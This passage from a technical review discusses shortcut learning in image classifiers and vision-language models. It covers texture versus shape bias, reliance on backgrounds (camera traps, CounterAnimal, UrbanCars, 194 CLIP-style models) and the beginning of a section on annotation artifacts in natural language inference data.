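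They also tested networks that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches of the picture, and so could not recognise a whole outline. These networks had the right category among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of restyled ones. Small surface details are apparently enough to classify most of ImageNet, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn shapes.

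### How cropping and blurring change the preference

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found little support for another possible explanation, suggested by work on simplicity bias, that networks prefer texture because it is simpler to learn. They trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter, using either the large or the small letter as the label. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

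A better explanation was how developers crop the training photographs. They usually cut out a random piece, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a piece often shows plenty of an animal's fur but only part of its outline, so the outline becomes a less reliable cue. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, the share of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 28.4% for a ResNet-50 and also rose for three other networks.

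Changing the colours and adding blur or noise made texture less reliable and had a similar effect. These are the results for a ResNet-50 as the researchers added one change after another:

| Training | Shape choices | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random pieces | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + changed colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + pieces of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
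| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training task mattered less. For example, a ResNet-50 that had first learned to detect how far a picture had been rotated chose the shape 32.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. SimCLR, which learns without labels, reached 37.0%, but ordinary training on photographs altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's effect. Replacing the network's convolutions with attention, another way of combining information across a picture, made hardly any difference.

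Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks retained information about shape. A simple classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, where guessing would give 6.25%. As with the birds on Waterbirds, the network encoded the information but made little use of it in its final decision.

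### More shape, but not always more robustness

Geirhos and colleagues hoped that relying on shape would also make networks robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb an object's surface more than its outline. Their network trained on restyled photographs handled most of the distortions they tested better than the ordinary network did, but not blur.

Results were less clear on a broader set of 15 corruptions, such as fog and motion blur. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. Training on ordinary and restyled photographs together reduced the score to 69.3, but the network trained only on restyled photographs, which had chosen shape 81% of the time, scored 77.3. Comparing that network with the ordinary one is somewhat unfair, because it was already 16 points less accurate on undamaged photographs.

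Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of favouring shape from the effect of varied training pictures by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings computed from the photographs. This made the networks favour shape but did not consistently improve their performance on corrupted images, whereas training on restyled photographs improved it considerably. Restyling therefore probably works mainly by making the training pictures more varied, and the stronger preference for shape may be a by-product.

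### Three objections and a different test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected the original conclusion itself. They raised three objections to the conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of shape. An image of a boat with the texture of chairs, for instance, contains recognisable parts of chairs.
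- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Networks that add up evidence from all over an image therefore received more evidence for the texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

Geirhos and colleagues had already run two relevant control experiments. In one, they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the rest of the picture white. The networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, which is consistent with the second objection. In the other, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but people still often chose the shape. The icons are therefore unlikely to fully explain why people preferred shape, although they could have made the instruction harder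 to follow.

Burgert and colleagues also objected to tests that force a choice between two cues, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a strange image without depending on it in ordinary ones. They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and is designed to keep edges sharp, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw a given photograph in only one version and chose from written category names instead of icons, with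 an extra button for "not clear".

The table gives the accuracy on altered photographs as a share of the accuracy on the originals:

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
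| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers removed much of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the conflict images had made this look like a preference for texture. Modern training, with more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, more than doubled the 28% without changing the network's design. Modern training is not a complete remedy, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, kept only 24%.

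The pattern also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Shuffling hurt the networks for everyday photographs most, while smoothing and greyscale hurt them little. Removing colour did the most damage in most of the medical collections, which included tissue slides and skin photographs. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour. Smoothing hurt the networks for tissue slides and blood cells moderately but those for retinas and skin very little. The networks for satellite images relied heavily on texture and also on colour, but they relied less on shape than the networks for everyday photographs did.

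This reliance on texture isn't necessarily a shortcut. A field seen from above has no typical outline, and its surface is a large part of what makes it a field. Similarly, the colour of a tissue slide may be a sign of disease, or it may only reflect the stain that one hospital uses.

### Did the shuffling simply do more damage?

A network can lose accuracy on altered images because it relies on the altered cue or because the alteration destroys a lot of information. Burgert and colleagues' alterations seem to have differed in strength. In their measurements, which used nearly the same settings as the main test, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

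Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe each image by a list of numbers computed with fixed filters, without a neural network. They then compare the spread between the category averages with the spread within the categories:

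J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J after the alteration / J before

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with ordinary blur and shape with a distortion that bends the picture without cutting it up. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under bending, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

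This shows that the ranking of texture and shape depends on how one matches the alterations, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. Blur also softens outlines, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. The damage score measures the information available to a particular set of filters, but a trained network may use other information.

Comparing people with networks is safer, because both saw the same altered photographs, so whatever the shuffle destroyed was missing for both. After the shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 kept 28%. That network also lost much more accuracy than people did when the researchers smoothed the texture.

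*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticised the conflict test for other reasons. The share of shape choices is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In one experiment, as the numbers inside networks were stored with less and less precision, the networks became less sensitive to both cues, but their shape score on the conflict images rose. Hermann and colleagues' result does not have this problem, since with all of the changes to the training photographs, the network recognised 38.3% of the shapes, up from 11.7%.

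Many of the textures in the conflict images are also hard to identify. Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed on the textures and shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes.

They therefore built a new set of images that show a shape or a texture on its own, in categories where people recognise it easily. A network gets 1 point if it ranks the right category first, half a point if it ranks it second, a third of a point if third, and so on. By this measure, texture accounted for 49% of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the old conflict images. However, the new test uses different categories for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. The test shows that the network can use both cues about equally well, but not which one it would follow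 if an object's shape and texture indicated different categories.

### Preference under conflict and loss under removal

The conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers, while the removal test measures how much worse it performs when one cue is weak and the others still point to the right answer. Jiang and colleagues note that the results need not contradict each other.

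Suppose a network adds up points for each category. A cat's shape always contributes 3 points for "cat". Its fur contributes 8 points in the 60% of photographs that show it clearly, and nothing in the others.

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, fur clear | 11 | 0 | Cat |
| Ordinary cat, fur unclear | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Texture removed | 3 | 0 | Cat |
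| Shape removed, fur clear | 8 | 0 | Cat |
| Shape removed, fur unclear | 0 | 0 | A guess |
| Cat with clear elephant skin | 3 | 8 | Elephant |

Removing texture does not reduce this network's accuracy, but removing shape forces it to guess on 40% of the photographs, so by the removal test it relies on shape. But it classifies every conflict image by texture, because style transfer always makes the elephant skin clear.

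The conflict test is usually more relevant to a legitimate object with an unusual surface. A sofa with a leopard-print cover, for example, is a rare combination in which the surface suggests the wrong answer. A network that recognises sofas with the texture smoothed away may still call this one a leopard. The removal test is more relevant to a plaster statue of a cat, whose surface gives little evidence for any animal.

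ResNet-50's 78% rate of texture choices is still a poor estimate of how often it would misclassify such a sofa. The print covers only the sofa, and the living room around it is further evidence that the object is furniture. The weaker preference for texture in the filled silhouettes also suggests a lower error rate.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, the last network in the removal table, is a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. It was almost as robust as people in the removal test. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that a larger version of CLIP chose the shape only about 60% of the time in the original conflict test. A developer who looked only at the removal test would conclude that CLIP classifies images much as people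 do.

Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied models that combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about a picture. These included GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and several open models. When the models had to pick one of the 16 categories, they chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time, much more often than ResNet-50 but much less often than people.

The wording of the question had some influence, with one model choosing the shape between 49% and 72% of the time depending on the prompt. People are also hard to redirect. In the study by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape still chose it about 70% of the time.

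The three models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect usually assigned nearly all the probability to either the shape's category or the texture's. In one model, these two categories were the top two answers for only 17.7% of the images. When a model mistakes a patterned sofa for a leopard, its probabilities may therefore not show that "sofa" was a serious alternative.

Language guidance during training also seems to make networks that only classify images rely less on texture and more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this shift on small conflict images.

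Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on images that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. They asked which object each image showed. People chose the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. None of the open models they tested, from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families and two newer Qwen versions, exceeded 61.0%, and the Gemma models chose the fine detail more often. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. This is only indirect evidence about texture and shape, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

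Prompts that explicitly asked for the coarse structure raised its share of answers to at most 67.5% in the four models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely. Prompts probably had little effect because the information was hard to extract. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal signals identified the coarse and fine objects with an average accuracy of at most 72%, compared with 96% or more for objects placed side by side. For two of the models, the researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the image network and left the model itself unchanged. With these inputs, the models chose the coarse structure about 99% of the time. With a different set, one model chose the fine detail 87% of the time and the other 99%. Such inputs can redirect a model, but a developer has to know in advance which cue the model should follow.

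## Animals and cars in unusual places: large vision-language models

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another cow by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

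Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and image models have changed a great deal since 2018. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, which presumably include many cows on beaches. It is hard to measure whether training on so many pictures has solved the problem.

### Camera traps and swapped backgrounds

For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. The background of such a camera hardly changes. They took 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days, and on pictures from nine new sites. The table gives the error rates:

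| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the scenery and halved the errors, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones, so the scenery can't be the whole explanation. The sites also differed in camera type, flash and viewing angle. Each site had its own mix of species too, so recognising the site would have helped a network predict the animal, much as recognising the hospital helped with pneumonia. Doubling the number of pictures per site raised accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites by only 0.4 points. Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to study how models perform after a change of region.

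In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background more cleanly. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The new background came from the same class as the object in one version and from a random class in another.

The first version controls for the effect of cutting and pasting. One network trained on ImageNet got 96.2% of the original photographs right, 82.3% with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% with one from a random class. Cutting and pasting therefore caused about 14 points of the 20-point loss, and the misleading background caused about 6. Across the networks trained on all of ImageNet, misleading backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 points for networks trained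 only on the nine classes.

The network does much worse than these averages when backgrounds are chosen to mislead it. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. With the most misleading insect background, the network classified 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Few users will encounter backgrounds chosen this way, but a classifier that relied on the object would be harder to fool.

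Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were also more accurate at classifying images from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Training a network on sixteen times as many pictures of the same classes made it more accurate overall, but misleading backgrounds still reduced its accuracy by almost as much as before.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a description

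CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and moves the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the program picks the description whose vector u has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector v:

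similarity = (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures for the task.

A vision-language model can learn a shortcut when captions leave out part of the image. As Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAGE*, the caption of a landbird photograph may mention only the bird. If most such photographs also show land, training moves the model's representation of the word "landbird" closer to those of both landbirds and land.

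A toy example with three numbers shows the consequence. The numbers stand for the features of a waterbird, the features of a landbird, and forest:

| | Waterbird | Landbird | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description "waterbird" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Description "landbird" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Picture of a gull in a forest | 1 | 0 | b |

Both descriptions have length 1, and both similarities are divided by the picture's length, so only the products matter, which are 1 for "waterbird" and 0.6b for "landbird". The model gives the wrong answer if b exceeds 1.67, which is most likely when a small gull appears in a large forest.

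Real models seem to combine objects and backgrounds in roughly this way. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds and compared each picture's vector with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The average similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on class labels.

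Background information in an image's vector causes errors only if it affects how well the vector matches the descriptions, and it apparently does. On Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto matching and mismatching backgrounds, Zaazou and Thomas measured a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of about 51% for both models, and Ye and colleagues measured 27.6% for a larger version of CLIP.

Web-scale training may weaken shortcuts, because billions of pictures include many rare combinations, and a model that has to distinguish thousands of forest animals gains little from recognising the forest. CLIP does much better than ImageNet networks on the usual robustness tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether this was only because CLIP had trained on pictures like those in the tests. Removing such pictures from the training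 data reduced CLIP's advantage only slightly.

But web pictures have their own regularities, which a model can also learn. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simple classifiers did, but had more trouble with text inside pictures and ambiguous words such as "crane".

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that a simplified version of CLIP learns to match captions with backgrounds when the two nearly always go together and the background signal is strong enough. To test whether fuller captions would help, they trained CLIP further on pictures in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. Even when the captions named both the object and the colour, the model was no more robust than one trained on class labels.

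### Polar bears on grass

Wang and colleagues suspected that the usual tests made CLIP look better than it was, because researchers had designed them around the mistakes of ImageNet networks. They built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's mistakes instead. They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept photographs with the two backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, provided that the difference was more than 5 percentage points. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 on "hard" ones. The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of the vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

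They then tested many other models on the same photographs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Small CLIP | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Large CLIP | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large CLIP | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
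| Largest CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the effect because the backgrounds were chosen using that model's best and worst results, which partly reflect luck. The selection didn't use the other models' results, but they all still did worse on the hard backgrounds. The drop was smaller for larger CLIP models and for models trained on carefully filtered data. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop by less than 2 points for medium and large models.

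Wang and colleagues also concluded that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. This is partly to be expected, because they had chosen the photographs to be difficult for CLIP, just as earlier researchers had chosen theirs to be difficult for ImageNet networks. The test also used ImageNet's categories, which the ImageNet networks had learned from labelled examples. The results suggest that different training data lead to different weaknesses, so a test designed around one kind of model can make another look more robust than it is.

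### Was it the background?

CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so the animals may differ in more than their backgrounds. For instance, flamingos in water are usually standing, while flamingos in the sky are flying. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how many of the errors the background caused.

Their method divides a picture into groups of similar patches, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the picture's similarity to the chosen description falls. If the answer is wrong and the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal's outline, the method counts it as a background error.

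CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background errors made up 6.2% of its mistakes on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones, or about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of all the hard ones. By this count, the background explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In about 60% of its errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

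*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It used a mask to isolate the animal before classifying it, but the drops of two strong CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, stayed almost unchanged.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues may miss some background errors, however. Suppose a jaguar's body contributes 10 points to "jaguar" and 9.5 to "cheetah", and the grassland behind it adds 1 point to "cheetah". The background changes the answer from "jaguar" to "cheetah", but the method would count the mistake as a confusion between similar animals, because most of the points for "cheetah" came from the body.

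Agarwal and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the background. To build their dataset, COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including beaches, railway tracks and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy on these 33,000 pictures was on average 23.8 percentage points lower than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

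Some of this loss may come from the editing, as it did in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. A fair control would be an edited picture with a typical background. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people who compared the edited pictures with the originals rated the object's preservation 4.86 out of 5, so damage to the object is probably not the main cause. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses another control, placing the object alone on black, white or random noise.

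COVAR also varies the object's size, viewing angle and position. Shrinking the object had the largest effect on background errors. For OpenAI's medium-sized CLIP, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of mistakes due to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. This fits the toy example, in which shrinking the gull makes the forest relatively stronger. The largest CLIP model was more accurate, but the background accounted for nearly as large a share of its mistakes on the shrunken objects (32.7%).

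### 194 models on cars with two misleading cues

CounterAnimal varies one cue, but a real photograph contains several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two cues at once. Each picture shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a pickup truck. The researchers pasted the car onto a city or country background and added a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight combinations. They found that training a network to ignore one cue often made it rely more on the other.

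Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models on UrbanCars. The models came from 16 families and had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 24 datasets, which ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion images. The researchers measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on both CelebA, where gender is the only spurious attribute, and UrbanCars, which has two.

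They summarised the results with Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one ranks the n models by size and again by score, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The value is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation of | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
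|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but on UrbanCars size had almost no correlation with performance (0.05). That value depends on how the researchers described the cars. With 80 other wordings, it rose to 0.19, which is still weak, and the correlation with the amount of data rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

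Models that are almost equally good on ImageNet can differ enormously on UrbanCars:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP, 400M | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2, bigG | 83.0% | 31.2% |

This is far more than chance could produce. Scores for single models on UrbanCars are multiples of 0.8%, which is consistent with 125 test pictures per group. With that many pictures, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A model's ImageNet accuracy is almost no help in predicting how it will handle a pickup truck next to a traffic light.

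Comparing scores between groups gives better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone. A zero-shot model has not been trained on the task and may favour one description, so it can score low without relying on the surroundings. For example, a model that ignored the surroundings but called 60% of all city cars "country" would score 40% in every city-car group.

Sarridis and colleagues calculated how model size correlated with accuracy in different parts of UrbanCars. The correlation was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. Larger models thus do better mainly on pictures where the context is helpful or only partly misleading.

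### Does making a model larger do harm?

Large models often differ from small ones in more than size, for example in their training data. Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, which gave 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, it was better in 10 and worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was better in 12, worse in 13 and equal in one, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

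This average is weak evidence that size does harm. Nine of the comparisons are between SigLIP or SigLIP 2 models, where the larger model scored 14.9 points lower on average. In the other 17, the larger model scored 1.5 points higher on average. Results also rise and fall with size within a set. For four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, ordered from smallest to largest, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Size doesn't seem to cause this kind of shortcut, though using a larger model seems to be an unreliable way to fix it.

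These models cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and using smaller patches may help more. In seven sets of models that differed only in patch size, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, although it slightly raised the score on CelebA. Larger patches may blur the boundary between a car and its surroundings.

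### What filtering the training data achieves

Sarridis and colleagues emphasize the quality of the training data above other factors. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute the gap of about 25 points to filtering alone.

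This goes too far, because the two averages cover models with different designs. The models trained on DFNDR-2B also benefited from "dataset reinforcement", which adds the output of other models to the training data. Other pairs of collections in the study give a different picture:

| Training collection | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-1B, unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
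| DataComp-1B, filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| LAION-2B, loosely filtered | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| DFN-2B, filtered | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |

Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered counterpart of CommonPool-1B, did far better than those trained on CommonPool-1B on ImageNet and CelebA, but no better on UrbanCars. These averages also mix different designs, so they don't show that filtering is useless. In seven sets of models that differed mainly in their training data, those trained on larger and more carefully filtered collections tended to do better. But filters usually select pictures that match their captions well, so they would tend to keep a picture of a pickup truck on a farm captioned "pickup truck".

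The study seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that larger models helped and more data did not. This is probably partly because CounterAnimal varies only the background. Larger models also did better on UrbanCars when only the background was misleading. As for data, Wang and colleagues compared collections of 400 million pictures or more, while Sarridis and colleagues included much smaller ones. Models trained on the smallest collection, with 13 million pictures, recognised only 3.8% of the ImageNet pictures, so their poor results on UrbanCars may reflect general weakness more than shortcuts.

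### Each new attribute doubles the number of groups

UrbanCars has twice as many groups as CelebA because it has one more spurious attribute with two values. In general, with C classes and M such attributes,

number of groups = C × 2^M

The table illustrates this for a task with two classes. The last column assumes that each cue matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other cues.

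| Spurious attributes | Groups | Test pictures, at 125 per group | Training pictures in which every cue is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 5% |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 16 | 2,000 | 0.0125% |
| 10 | 2,048 | 256,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

With ten cues, even a collection of 10 billion pictures would probably contain none in which all ten are misleading. Real cues are not independent. Traffic lights and city streets go together, for example, which makes mixed combinations even rarer.

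Worst-group scores are also not directly comparable between tests with different numbers of groups, because the lowest score tends to drop by chance as the number of groups grows. If a model's true accuracy is 60% in every group and each group has 125 test pictures, its lowest group score would average about 54% with 8 groups and about 45% with 2,048.

Developers can't avoid the problem by testing one attribute at a time. A model might handle a pickup truck on a city street and one next to a traffic light, but fail when both cues, each typical of city cars, appear together.

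### Models that answer questions about pictures

Wang and colleagues also tested two early question-answering systems on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 animals to choose from. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy backgrounds to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but both systems were much less accurate on easy backgrounds to begin with.

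Large vision-language models can also report objects that are not there. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for nearby objects that affect whether a model reports a particular object. The effect varies so much that an average over all objects would hide the large effect for baby pacifiers, where a teething toy made a difference of 40 to 75 points in the five sets of results. For hard disk drives, the strongest cues, such as a printer or a keyboard, made a difference of less than 5 points.

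*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In one test, the researchers removed an object from a photograph and asked the model whether the object was present. If the model still answered yes, it must have been relying on the surroundings or on associations it learned in training. The researchers then trained the models to suppress such answers while keeping their correct ones, which reduced these errors in most tests.

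Zaazou and Thomas instead changed the image network. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds, averaged the resulting vectors, and trained the network to produce that average whatever the background. With a simple classifier on top, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when every bird in the classifier's training set had a matching background. The method requires someone to decide beforehand that the network should ignore the background. It would not stop a model from relying on a cue in the object itself, such as its texture.

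The three models in the unlearning study have only about seven to nine billion parameters, and the 194 models have at most 3.6 billion. These results are therefore weak evidence about the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026, which are more capable and were trained differently. Larger models might recognise a pickup truck reliably in any surroundings, but the UrbanCars results are a reason not to infer this from their general accuracy. A convincing test would show these larger models the same truck in every combination of background and nearby object, including some combinations that no public benchmark contains.

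## Text: negation words, sentence patterns and answer length

In text, a word, a sentence pattern or the length of an answer can accompany the right label, as pasture accompanies cows in photos. Researchers have studied this most in natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, the dataset on which group DRO did much better than upweighting. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither.

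### How "never" became a sign of contradiction

To build MultiNLI and an earlier collection, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had developed habits. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that at least three people were there; for the neutral sentence, that she was trying to provide for her family; and for the contradiction, that she was not taking money.

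Many workers used the same strategies. They made a detail vaguer for an entailment, added a reason or purpose for a neutral sentence, and inserted a word such as "no", "never" or "nothing" for a contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged this. The sample answer for SNLI described two running dogs as "animals outdoors", and both words came to predict entailment in the data.

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, plus some letter sequences for MultiNLI.

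| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

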